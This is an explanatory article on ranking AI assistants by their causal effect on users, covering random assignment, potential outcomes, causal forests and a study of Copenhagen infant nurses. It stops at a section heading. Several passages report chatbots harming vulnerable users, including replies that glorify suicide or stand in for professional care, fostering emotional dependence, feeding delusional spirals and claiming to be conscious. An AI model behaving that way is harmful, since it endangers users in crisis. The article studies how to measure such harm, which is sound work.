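# Ranking AI assistants by their effect on users: random assignment and causal machine learning

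## What it means to rank AI assistants by their effect on users

An AI assistant is the whole system a user interacts with, including the language model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, memory and interface. Examples are ChatGPT and a companion character in an app such as Replika. Ranking assistants by their effect on users means ordering them by what happens to the people who use them. By contrast, researchers mostly rank assistants for safety by grading their responses to test prompts. A regulator weighing action against a product, a hospital choosing a symptom checker or a parent choosing a chatbot for a child wants to know whether fewer users would have come to harm if the same people had used assistant B instead of assistant A.

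The methods for ranking AI assistants by their effect on users come from research on human providers. Some courts assign cases to judges by rotation, and some hospitals assign patients to whichever nurse is free. When such a rule is unrelated to a case's likely outcome, researchers call the assignment quasi-random and can attribute differences in results to the judge or nurse. Causal forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, can then estimate how a provider's effect varies from person to person. To apply this design to AI, researchers first need to define the effect exactly and explain how it differs from a test score.

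### Test scores and effects

A benchmark is a standard test of a model's or assistant's outputs. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe one by Singapore's media regulator and the research nonprofit FAR.AI in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. A language model played six fictional people in a suicidal crisis, each at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns with six products in eight configurations, and a second model marked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or standing in for professional care. The second model made five or more marks in 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.7% with Replika and 82.5% with Grok 4.3.

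Those are big differences between products that anyone can use today, but no real person in crisis took part. The percentages count conversations that contained bad replies, so nobody can work out from them how many users would have ended up worse off. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, describe this as a measurement gap. A grader can find manipulative language in a reply, but learning whether that language changed the user's decision requires measuring the user.

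The gap between two models can also change when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) randomly assigned online workers to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b and had them answer exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with the model. Without users, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. With users, the gap fell to 9 points when workers went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question alone. Workers gave the chatbot less complete questions than the benchmark did. They also sometimes caught mistakes in the chatbot's reasoning, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o. The study measured exam accuracy, not safety, and GPT-4o stayed ahead, but two models that start out closer together could easily rank in the opposite order once people use them.

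Two assistants can also give the same output but affect users differently because users trust one more than the other. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use the example of a radiologist who sees a model's suggested diagnosis. They assume that radiologists follow a model more readily when it has a good record. A trusted model's correct suggestions therefore help patients more than the same suggestions from a distrusted model, and its wrong ones do more harm.

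Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap and quick, and developers can run them before release, when there are no users to observe. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that once an experiment on people has linked a pattern in an assistant's replies to a measured change in users, a test for that pattern can serve as a proxy for that change.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write the regulator's question in terms of potential outcomes. Number the assistants from 1 to $K$ and let 0 stand for no AI at all. Each of these options is an arm. For person $i$, the potential outcome $Y_i(k)$ is what would happen to that person under arm $k$: say, 1 if they come to harm within six months and 0 if they don't. The average effect of assistant $k$ against arm $j$, over a stated population, is

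$$\tau_{k,j} = E[Y(k) - Y(j)].$$

A negative value means that fewer people come to harm with $k$ than with $j$. Setting $j = 0$ compares $k$ with no AI, which can matter more than the order of the assistants. Suppose 2.8% of a group would come to harm with A and 2.4% with B. B ranks above A regardless of how many would come to harm with no assistant. If that figure is 2%, both assistants increase harm, and a parent might sensibly choose neither. If it is 4%, both reduce harm, and banning A could increase harm among people who didn't switch to another assistant.

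Averages can hide a good deal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an average effect near zero can go together with large gains for some subgroups and large losses for others. So researchers also define the conditional effect, the average effect among people who share measured characteristics $x$, such as age or a past diagnosis:

$$\tau_{k,j}(x) = E[Y(k) - Y(j) \mid X = x].$$

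This is the function that a causal forest estimates.

We observe only one potential outcome for each person. If a teenager spent the winter confiding in Replika, we can't observe how that winter would have gone with ChatGPT. A benchmark usually has an answer key or a scoring rubric, but an effect on users has neither. Wager and Athey (2017) point out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that, because the other outcome is unobserved, researchers cannot in general check an estimated effect against a test set as they would a prediction. Confidence in the estimate has to come from how people ended up in each study group and from statistical theory.

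### One pair of assistants, two rankings

Take two assistants and two sorts of user, with invented numbers for how many come to harm.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1% | 2% |
| Vulnerable users | 10% | 4% |
| Everyone, if 20% are vulnerable | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Everyone, if 10% are vulnerable | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The conditional effect of B against A is +1 percentage point for ordinary users and −6 points for vulnerable ones. The average effect weights these by each group's share of the population. With 20% vulnerable it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 points, and B is safer. With 10% vulnerable it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.3 points, and A is safer. The ranking flips when the vulnerable share crosses one in seven. The assistants are the same in the last two rows of the table and only the users differ, so a ranking holds for a particular population. A school and a crisis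 service could read the same trial and rightly choose differently. If they could tell who is vulnerable, they would do even better to give B to those users and A to the rest. With 20% vulnerable, that would lower the harm rate to 1.6%.

Some evidence suggests that vulnerability matters this much. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an AI judge score the same answers with and without a profile of the user. The answers averaged about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a profile, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. Scores dropped for all three models, which is stronger evidence that harm depends on the user than that the models' ranking does. These are again a judge's scores, and the study did not observe any actual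 harm.

### Why users' own choices mislead

Comparing people who already use A with people who already use B can rank the assistants wrongly. Suppose the numbers in the table apply to 10,000 people, 2,000 of them vulnerable, and B has a reputation for being kind, so 80% of the vulnerable people choose it but only 20% of the others do. B then has 3,200 users, half of them vulnerable, and 96 of its users (3%) come to harm. A has 6,800 users, of whom 104 (about 1.5%) come to harm. B's harm rate is about twice A's, even though B is the safer assistant for this population.

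The same thing has happened with real treatments. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a study of kidney stones in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The puncture had the higher overall rate because doctors used it mostly on small stones, which were easier to treat. They used surgery on 77% of the large stones and only 24% of the small ones.

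Analysts can adjust for what drove the choice by comparing similar people, as long as someone recorded it. In the kidney case, it was the size of the stone. With assistants, it might be loneliness, a bad month or skill with computers, and much of this is never recorded. Adjustment can also change the estimate a lot. In one set of job-training data that the textbook reanalyses, trainees earned $8,506 less than the comparison group before adjustment and $1,068 more after it.

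Choice biases a comparison most when people know what suits them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates this with 500 simulated patients and a treatment that lowers their health score by about 0.5 on average. When a "perfect doctor" treats only the patients who stand to benefit, the treated score 2.17 higher than the untreated. When a second doctor assigns the treatment by coin toss, the treated score 0.55 lower, which is close to the true average effect. Users who try several assistants and settle on the one that helps are selecting as the perfect doctor does, but less accurately.

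Random assignment works because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on a person's loneliness or any other trait. If the 10,000 people are split by coin toss, each assistant gets about 5,000 users, roughly 1,000 of them vulnerable. About 140 people come to harm with A and 120 with B, which recovers the rates of 2.8% and 2.4%. With groups of this size, though, about one trial in ten would show less harm with A by chance. The comparison estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to an assistant, whatever the person then used.

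### Four assumptions

A difference in outcomes between groups equals an effect only if people's group is unrelated to their potential outcomes, at least among people with the same measured characteristics. Assigning people by coin toss guarantees this, assigning them by rotation or workload makes it plausible, and letting them choose usually makes it false.

Everyone in the population also needs a positive chance of being assigned to every arm. Statisticians call this condition overlap, and the chance the assignment probability or propensity score. If a platform never sends minors to assistant B, its data contain no minors using B, and any estimate of B's effect on them is a guess based on adults.

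Each arm must be a single, well-defined treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives body weight as an example of a poorly defined one, since people lose weight by diet, exercise or surgery, and these may affect lifespan quite differently. "Using ChatGPT" is also poorly defined until researchers specify the model version, system prompt and memory settings.

Finally, one person's assignment must not change another person's outcome. Vaccines violate this condition because one person's flu shot also protects friends who never had one. An AI assistant may violate it too, if users pass its advice on to their friends. Statisticians call this spillover "interference". The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) requires both well-defined arms and no interference. In AI trials, model updates can violate the first requirement, and shared advice can violate the second.

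### What counts as harm

A trial also needs an outcome to record for each person, and the possible outcomes differ a lot. In medicine, the outcome can be a wrong decision. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions with an AI tool that, unknown to them, answered some questions wrongly. The tool improved their accuracy but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. One tool could therefore rank above another by overall accuracy but below it by the mistakes it caused.

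Advice on whether to seek care can miss emergencies or send people for care they don't need. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test on written cases in which ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. An assistant that sent everybody to the emergency department would rank best on missed emergencies and worst on needless visits.

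Shifted beliefs and emotional dependence are harder to record, and dependence takes time to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot and researchers scored them on standard scales, including one for problematic use. A trial that stopped after one conversation would have had little chance of detecting dependence.

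Self-harm and delusion are the most serious outcomes and the hardest to study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group for such users. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 confirmed messages, and 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. The logs show how severe the harm can be, but they can't be used to rank chatbots because the study has no comparison group.

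Because severe harm is rare, researchers look for earlier signs. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours in an assistant's replies, including claiming to be conscious and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Their best detector found about three quarters of the cases that a human annotator had marked. They call these behaviours risk factors because one affectionate reply may be harmless, and the damage depends on the user and builds up over many conversations. Ranking assistants by risk factors would require far fewer people than ranking them by self-harm, but it would measure effects on users only if the behaviours predicted what happens to users.

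A ranking depends on which outcome is measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound estimate on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". When several outcomes matter, the ranking also depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose that among 1,000 users, assistant A misses five emergencies and causes 50 needless hospital visits, while B misses three and causes 120. B misses two fewer emergencies but causes 70 more needless visits, so it is the safer choice only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than 35 needless visits.

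## How causal forests compare several providers at once

The invented table of ordinary and vulnerable users showed the effect for each group directly, because only one trait mattered. A real trial records many traits, such as age, loneliness, past diagnoses and hours of use, and nobody knows beforehand which ones change the effect. As Wager and Athey point out, researchers who search through subgroups and report only the most striking ones may be reporting chance results. Trial protocols therefore name the subgroups in advance, but this makes it hard to discover strong effects in groups nobody thought of. A causal forest searches the data for such groups and keeps that search separate from estimating their effects.

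A simpler approach is to compare each person with the most similar people in the other arm. This works badly with many traits, because two people who match on age and sex rarely match on thirty other traits. Wager and Athey simulated 500 people and a treatment with no effect. When they matched people to their ten nearest neighbours, the mean squared error of the estimates rose from 0.21 with 2 traits to 0.33 with 30, while the causal forest's error stayed at 0.02.

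### A tree that splits where effects differ

A causal forest consists of trees. To build one that compares two assistants, A and B, the algorithm starts with everyone in a single group. It tries different ways of dividing the group in two, such as by whether users are older than 25 or score above 7 on a loneliness scale, and keeps the division for which the effect of B relative to A differs most between the two parts. It then divides each part in the same way until the groups, called leaves, are small. The estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its B users minus the average outcome of its A users.

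Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, the paper behind the current version of the method, score a split of $n_P$ people into parts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people by

$$\Delta = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_P^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2,$$

where $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the estimated effects in the two parts. The fraction favours even splits and the squared term favours large differences in effect. (To save computing time, their software uses a close approximation to this score.) In the invented table, B's effects on ordinary and vulnerable users differ by 7 percentage points, so with 20% of people vulnerable, a split on vulnerability scores 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.07², or about 0.0008. A split on whether people were born in an odd or an even year scores close to zero.

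A decision tree built for prediction splits where outcomes differ. If older people come to harm more often with both assistants, it will split on age, even if age has no bearing on which assistant is safer. Which traits matter also depends on the outcome. Athey and colleagues imagine a medical treatment whose effect on survival depends on whether the patient smokes, while its effect on the length of the hospital stay depends on the hospital's size and location. An analyst who cares about both missed emergencies and emotional dependence should therefore grow a separate forest for each.

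### Honesty

Searching many traits for differences in effect will turn some up even if none exist. Suppose that B has exactly the same effect on everyone and the trial records 20 irrelevant traits. If the estimated difference in effect for each trait has a standard error of one percentage point, the largest of the 20 estimates will typically be about two points by chance. A tree that splits on that trait and then estimates the effects from the same people will show a two-point difference that doesn't exist.

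Wager and Athey prevent this with a rule they call honesty, which lets a tree use a person's outcome either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, but not both. In their main version, the algorithm draws a random subsample of people for each tree and divides it in half. It uses one half to choose the splits, then sorts the other half into the finished tree's leaves and estimates the effects from that half's outcomes alone. In the example, the difference in the second half would be zero on average, because the difference in the first half arose by chance.

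Halving the data is less wasteful than it sounds, because the algorithm draws new halves for every tree. It therefore uses each person's data to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

### From many trees to one set of weights

A single tree depends heavily on which people are in its subsample, so a forest averages over many trees. The default is 2,000 in grf, a free package that Athey, Tibshirani and Wager wrote for the statistical language R. Each tree has its own subsample, and the algorithm randomly varies which traits it considers at each split.

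In the current version, the trees don't produce the final estimate themselves. They determine how much each person in the trial counts when the analyst estimates the effect for someone with traits $x$, say a 16-year-old with a history of depression. Let $T_i(x)$ be the set of trees in which person $i$ shares a leaf with $x$, and $n_b(x)$ the number of people in that leaf in tree $b$. With $B$ trees in all, the weight of person $i$ is

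$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b \in T_i(x)} \frac{1}{n_b(x)}.$$

If person $i$ shares a leaf with the 16-year-old in 500 of 2,000 trees, and each of those leaves holds 10 people, the weight is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The weights of everyone in the trial add up to 1. People who resemble the 16-year-old in the traits that change the effect get more weight, and resemblance in other traits hardly matters.

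Athey and colleagues switched from averaging the trees' own estimates to this weighting because, for many statistical problems, an estimate from a handful of people is biased, and averaging thousands of such estimates doesn't remove the bias.

### Removing what is already predictable

Before growing the causal forest, the software fits two ordinary prediction forests. One estimates $m(x)$, the expected outcome for a person with traits $x$ whichever arm they are in. The other estimates $e(x)$, the assignment probability. The analysis then uses only what these predictions leave unexplained. With two arms, and $W_i = 1$ for people assigned to B, the estimate is

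$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(W_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(W_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

The term $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ is how much worse person $i$ fared than similar people usually do. The term $W_i - \hat e(X_i)$ is their actual assignment (1 for B, 0 for A) minus their estimated chance of getting B, so someone with an 80% chance of B scores 0.2 if they got B and −0.8 if they got A. The software predicts each person's values from trees that didn't use that person's data, so their own outcome doesn't influence its prediction.

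This step, called centring, matters when people choose their own assistant. People in the same leaf still differ, and if the lonelier ones tend to pick B, a plain comparison makes it look as if B caused their loneliness. Athey and colleagues found that centring cut the mean squared error by 52% to 63% in simulations where a trait influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the treatment's effect varied between people. Centring made almost no difference when a coin toss decided the treatment.

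### Several arms in one regression

The same idea extends to any number of assistants. The analyst picks one arm as the baseline and gives each person a list $W_i$ of zeros and ones, with one entry for every other arm. With assistants 1 to 4 and assistant 1 as the baseline, a user of assistant 3 has $W_i = (0, 1, 0)$ and a user of assistant 1 has $(0, 0, 0)$. According to the grf documentation's *multi_arm_causal_forest* page, the estimate for a person with traits $x$ solves a weighted least-squares problem:

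$$\hat\tau(x) = \arg\min_{\tau}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\Big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i) - c(x) - \big\langle W_i - \hat e(X_i),\ \tau\big\rangle\Big)^2.$$

Here $\hat e(X_i)$ lists the probabilities of the non-baseline arms, $c(x)$ is an intercept, and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add the products". If all four assistants are equally likely, a user of assistant 3 has a centred list of (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25). The solution $\hat\tau(x)$ has three entries, the effects of assistants 2, 3 and 4 relative to assistant 1 for people like $x$.

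When everyone has the same assignment probabilities, as in a simple trial, the estimated effect of assistant 3 is the weighted average of $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ among its users, minus the same average among users of assistant 1.

Since all the comparisons come from one regression, they are consistent with each other. If assistant 3 raises harm by 2 points relative to assistant 1, and assistant 2 raises it by 0.5 points, then assistant 3 is 1.5 points worse than assistant 2, and the four assistants can be ranked in a single order for that user. Separate forests for each pair would use different neighbours for each comparison, and could rank 1 ahead of 2, 2 ahead of 3 and 3 ahead of 1. An earlier tool, which the policytree documentation's *multi_causal_forest* page now lists as deprecated, compared each arm with all the others pooled, so the comparison group was slightly different for each arm.

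Sharing one set of weights also means the splits have to compromise between the comparisons, because the trait that distinguishes people for whom assistant 2 is dangerous may be irrelevant to assistant 3. If the trial includes a group without AI, that group is a natural baseline, because each entry of $\hat\tau(x)$ then shows whether an assistant does more harm than having no assistant.

### A score for each person and arm

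A forest gives an order for each type of user. To rank assistants for a whole population, or for a group such as minors, the analyst needs averages, and averaging the forest's own estimates would carry over their errors. The usual remedy is the doubly robust score. For person $i$ and arm $k$, it is

$$\hat\Gamma_{i,k} = \hat\mu_k(X_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = k\}}{\hat e_k(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_k(X_i)\big),$$

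where $A_i$ is the arm the person was in, $\hat e_k$ the probability of arm $k$, and $\hat\mu_k$ the predicted outcome under arm $k$. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, build $\hat\mu_k$ for two arms from pieces the forest already has: the overall prediction $\hat m$, the assignment probabilities and the estimated effects.

Suppose a person is equally likely to use any of four assistants, and their predicted risk of harm with assistant $k$ is 0.04. If they used another assistant, their harm score for assistant $k$ is the prediction, 0.04. If they used assistant $k$ and came to harm, it is 0.04 + 0.96/0.25 = 3.88. If they used it and came to no harm, it is 0.04 − 0.04/0.25 = −0.12. These scores are meaningful only when averaged over many people.

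The average score equals the true risk even when the predicted risk is wrong, as long as the assignment probabilities are right. Suppose the true risk is 0.06 and the prediction is 0.04. Users of assistant $k$ then have an average score of 0.06 × 3.88 − 0.94 × 0.12 = 0.12. They make up a quarter of the trial, and everyone else scores 0.04, so the overall average is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.06. The average is also right when the prediction is correct but the probabilities are wrong, because the errors $Y_i - \hat\mu_k$ then average zero, and dividing them by the wrong probability doesn't change that. The average is wrong only when both the prediction and the probabilities are wrong. If the true risk is 0.06 and 40% of people got assistant $k$, but the analyst used 0.04 and 25%, the average is 0.072.

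To rank the assistants, the analyst averages each one's scores over everybody in the trial and puts the averages in order. Averaging over only the minors gives a ranking for minors.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wager and Athey proved that, as the sample grows, a forest's estimate for a given $x$ converges to the true conditional effect. They also proved that its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the curve's width can be validly estimated from the data. These results justify a confidence interval. Athey and colleagues extended the results to the weighting version of the forest and to lists of treatments, so they also cover the regression for several arms.

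The results need two of the assumptions from the previous section: overlap, and assignment unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same traits. They also require that people's outcomes be independent of one another and that expected outcomes change gradually with the traits. The trees must be honest, give every trait some chance of being chosen at each split, and never split off a very small fraction of a group.

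The size of each tree's subsample must also grow in proportion to $n^\beta$, where $n$ is the number of people and $\beta$ lies above a threshold that rises with the number of traits. With ten traits, Wager and Athey's formula puts the threshold at 0.986 or higher. Taken literally, this means each tree in a trial of 10,000 people would draw about 8,800 of them. The trees would then share so many people that averaging them would remove little noise, and the forest's error would shrink extremely slowly as the trial grew. The threshold comes from a worst case, and Wager and Athey think it could probably be lower when only a few traits matter.

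In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so with 2 traits, but only 85% of the time with 30. In a harder case, where the effect rose steeply in one corner of the data, coverage fell from 94% with 2 traits to 73% with 8, despite a sample of 10,000. Forests underestimate peaks in the effect because they average over neighbours, and the neighbours of an extreme person are mostly less extreme. If an assistant is especially dangerous for a small group of very vulnerable users, a forest will tend to understate that danger.

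Each interval also applies to only one set of traits. If an analyst picks the user with the largest estimated difference between assistants out of 10,000 and reports that user's interval, the analyst is again searching for subgroups.

### What random assignment makes easier

In a randomised trial, the researchers set the assignment probabilities, so they can use the true values. The average of the doubly robust scores is then correct even if the outcome predictions are poor. Researchers usually have to estimate the probabilities when human providers, such as the Copenhagen nurses in the next section, are assigned quasi-randomly.

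Even in a randomised trial, comparisons are imprecise when each assistant has few users. In a trial with 10,000 people, four assistants and a harm rate of about 4%, each assistant has 2,500 users, and the difference in harm rates between two assistants has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. With ten assistants, the margin grows to 1.7 points. In a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the four-assistant trial, each assistant has 250 users, of whom about 10 come to harm, and the margin is 3.4 points, nearly as large as the harm rate. A causal forest faces the same limits and can only help by choosing its groups well.

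Randomisation also doesn't help with a large number of traits. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, point out that if the number of traits grows as fast as the logarithm of the sample size, no method is guaranteed to converge to the true conditional effect without further assumptions. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is only about 9. Researchers commonly assume that a few traits account for most of the variation in the effect, which may well be true, but the data can't confirm it.

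### Related methods

The causal forest is one of several methods that turn the estimation of effects into prediction problems. Its closest relative is the R-learner, which looks for the function $\tau$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big(\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big) - \tau(X_i)\big(W_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)\Big)^2 + \Lambda(\tau),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a penalty on complicated functions. Any prediction method can do the minimising, including a neural network. The forest in grf solves a local version of the problem, using its weights to focus on people like $x$. Athey and Wager note an advantage of this approach. Who comes to harm may depend on a great many things while the effect of switching assistants depends on only a few, and the R-learner can then learn the effect faster than it learns to predict the outcome.

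The X-learner estimates each person's missing outcome. It fits one model to the users of A and another to the users of B. For each B user, it subtracts the A model's prediction from the actual outcome, and for each A user, it subtracts the actual outcome from the B model's prediction. It then predicts these differences from people's traits. This works well when one arm is much larger than the other, because the larger arm supports a good model. With several assistants, the analyst has to repeat the procedure for each comparison.

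The DR-learner subtracts one arm's doubly robust score from another's and predicts the difference from people's traits. It suits experiments with many arms because every person has a score for every arm, but an arm's scores are very noisy when people have a small probability of being assigned to it.

Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, suggests that companies with plenty of data and machine-learning staff will tend to prefer flexible learners built on neural networks or similar models. The causal forest suits researchers who have less data and need standard errors.

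### Testing whether the differences are real

A forest's estimates vary from person to person even when the true effect doesn't. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and a treatment that did nothing, and an ordinary random forest still estimated different effects for different people. They therefore treat machine learning output as a rough guess $S$ at each person's effect and use other people's data to test how good the guess is.

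The researcher fits the model on one part of the sample. In the other part, with $W$ for the treatment and $p$ for its probability, the researcher runs a regression that includes the terms

$$\beta_1\,(W - p) + \beta_2\,(W - p)\,(S - E[S]).$$

$\beta_1$ is the average effect. $\beta_2$ shows how much the true effects change with the guesses, and $\beta_1 + \beta_2(S - E[S])$ is the best linear predictor of the effect. If $\beta_2$ is 1, people whose guessed effects differ by one point have true effects that differ by one point on average. If it is 0, either the effect is the same for everyone or the guesses don't predict it. When the treatment did nothing, replacing the guesses with the best linear predictor reduced the error by about 65% on average.

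The same paper also sorts people by $S$ into, say, five equal groups and estimates the average effect in each, called the sorted group effects. Comparing the top and bottom groups on traits such as age and diagnosis then shows who is most affected. Because the results depend on how the sample happened to be divided, the paper repeats the division many times and reports the median.

Apparent differences in effect can vanish once the analysis accounts for how people are grouped. Athey and Wager analysed simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, based on a real experiment that taught pupils that intelligence can grow. When they ignored which school pupils attended, the forest seemed to find large and clear differences in effect. When they treated each school as a unit, $\beta_2$ was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, which is compatible with no differences. The forest had picked up quirks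 shared by pupils in the same school that did not carry over to other schools. The same error could arise in a trial that recruits chatbot users through schools or clinics. Athey and Wager did find that the effect varied with one of two traits that the researchers had named in advance, so it is still useful to name the likely traits before the trial.

A best linear projection estimates how the effect varies with a few chosen traits, such as age. The analyst regresses each person's doubly robust score for the effect (the difference between two arms' scores) on those traits. The coefficients come with standard errors, but they capture only straight-line relationships.

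Rank-weighted average treatment effects measure how well a rule picks out the people who benefit most. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) takes any rule that ranks people by priority and calculates, for each fraction $u$, how much larger the average benefit is among the top $u$ of people than among everyone. In the invented table with 20% vulnerable users, switching from A to B prevents harm to 6 in 100 vulnerable users, causes harm to 1 in 100 ordinary ones, and reduces harm by 0.4 points overall. A rule that puts every vulnerable user first gains 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 points at $u$ = 0.2, 1.4 points at $u$ = 0.5 and, like any rule, zero at $u$ = 1. The rank-weighted effect is a weighted area under the curve of these gains. The rule should come from separate data, since a rule tested on the people it came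 from looks better than it is. Using this method, the paper found no significant differences in effect in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but clear ones in a large advertising trial.

### Ranking people and ranking assistants

All of these tests concern one treatment, or one pair of assistants. They assess whether some people benefit more than others from switching from A to B, and rank people by that benefit, but they don't rank the assistants. If B prevents harm to 2 in 100 users of every kind, $\beta_2$ is zero and there is nobody to prioritise, yet B ranks above A. If B prevents harm to 1 in 100 ordinary users and 6 in 100 vulnerable ones, the tests will find large differences between people, but B is still the safer choice for everyone. Differences between people change the ranking of assistants only when the effect changes sign, as it does in the invented table. Even then,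 matching users to assistants helps only if the forest can identify which users do better with which assistant. The later section on how far to trust a ranking takes up that question.

In the study that Chernozhukov and colleagues use as their example, the government of the Indian state of Haryana tried 75 combinations of incentives, text-message reminders and local ambassadors to get more children immunised. The researchers did the two tasks separately. They first used another method to pick the best combination, which raised monthly measles vaccinations by 44%, and then used the tests above to find where that combination worked best. An analyst with 75 assistants could do the same, but would learn only how the winner's effect varied, not whether a different assistant was best for some users.

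### How researchers use causal forests

Rehill reviewed 133 peer-reviewed papers up to April 2024 that applied causal forests, most of them in economics and health. Of these, 54 used experiments. Another 72 adjusted for recorded traits instead, and most of those didn't report checking that people of every type had a real chance of each treatment. Only seven of the experimental papers stated which assignment probabilities they used, and all seven used estimates. The researchers had set the true probabilities themselves, and using those would probably have been better. This mistake is easy to make because the software silently estimates the probabilities unless the user supplies them.

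The studies used a median of 17 traits, and many had small samples. Few tested whether the differences they found were real; 12 papers used a best linear projection and 9 used rank-weighted effects or something similar. Many more papers plotted a histogram of the individual estimates (33 papers), which can't separate real variation from noise, or counted how often the forest split on each trait (35 papers), which gives no measure of uncertainty. A best linear projection regresses doubly robust scores on people's traits, but seven papers regressed the forest's estimates instead. Rehill calls this a bad idea because the results are probably biased and the standard errors too small. He recommends that researchers test whether effects vary at all before they describe who is affected most.

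## What random assignment has shown about human providers

A causal forest with several arms can treat each human provider or AI assistant as a separate arm. Johansen (2024), in *Optimal Treatment Allocation under Constraints*, did this with the nurses who visited newborns in Copenhagen in the 1960s. The study compares dozens of nurses, follows the children they visited until middle age, and relies on an everyday staffing routine instead of a planned trial.

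### Infant nurses in Copenhagen

Denmark began sending nurses to the homes of newborns in 1937 to reduce infant deaths. By the 1960s far fewer infants died, and the nurses mostly monitored babies' health and advised parents. A Copenhagen family received about 13 visits in the child's first year, and the nurse recorded the baby's weight, feeding and home conditions on a standard form. Johansen and several collaborators used neural networks to read the handwritten forms for children born between 1959 and 1967, then linked them to national registers of education and earnings. They began with 92,902 records, and their main sample is the 75,318 children they could match to the registers, a nurse and a district.

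The study covers 112 nurses. Johansen left out any nurse whose name appeared on fewer than 100 records, partly for confidentiality and partly because a rare name was often a misreading of a common one.

The city had 16 nurse districts, with about six nurses in each. The programme aimed for around 160 children per nurse, and Johansen infers that a new baby usually went to the nurse in the district who had the fewest children at the time. If so, assignment would be quasi-random among children from the same district and birth year, because a nurse's workload on the day of a birth is unrelated to the baby's prospects.

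### Checking the assignment

Across the city, the nurses served different kinds of families. If we rank the nurses by the average schooling of the mothers they visited, mothers visited by the top quarter of nurses averaged 11.8 years of schooling, and those visited by the bottom quarter averaged 10.6. Most of this gap reflects differences between rich and poor districts.

Johansen therefore compared nurses only within 137 groups of children from the same district and birth year, and tested whether children with different nurses still differed at birth. The test shuffled the children among the nurses in each group 1,000 times, keeping each nurse's number of children the same, and counted how often the shuffled data showed larger differences than the real data. Chance could explain the differences in low birth weight, sex and absent fathers, but not the difference in early birth. Two nurses'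 shares of children born before their due date differed by about one percentage point more than chance predicts, and none of the 1,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

Johansen's explanation is that some nurses were stricter about which births they recorded as early. That is possible, but a strict nurse would leave out babies born only slightly early, so the babies she did record should have been born earlier on average. The test found no such difference, though it covered only 8,619 children and could easily have missed one. Birth weight is more reassuring, since a real excess of premature babies should also have shown up as lower birth weights.

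The imbalance itself is too small to matter much. Even if an early birth reduced a person's income by 20,000 Danish kroner (DKK) a year, a one-point difference in early births would change average income by only DKK 200. The greater worry is that nurses' caseloads also differed in ways that nobody recorded. The shuffling test didn't include parents' schooling, and a separate test of selected traits found that small differences remained in some.

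### How much the nurses differed

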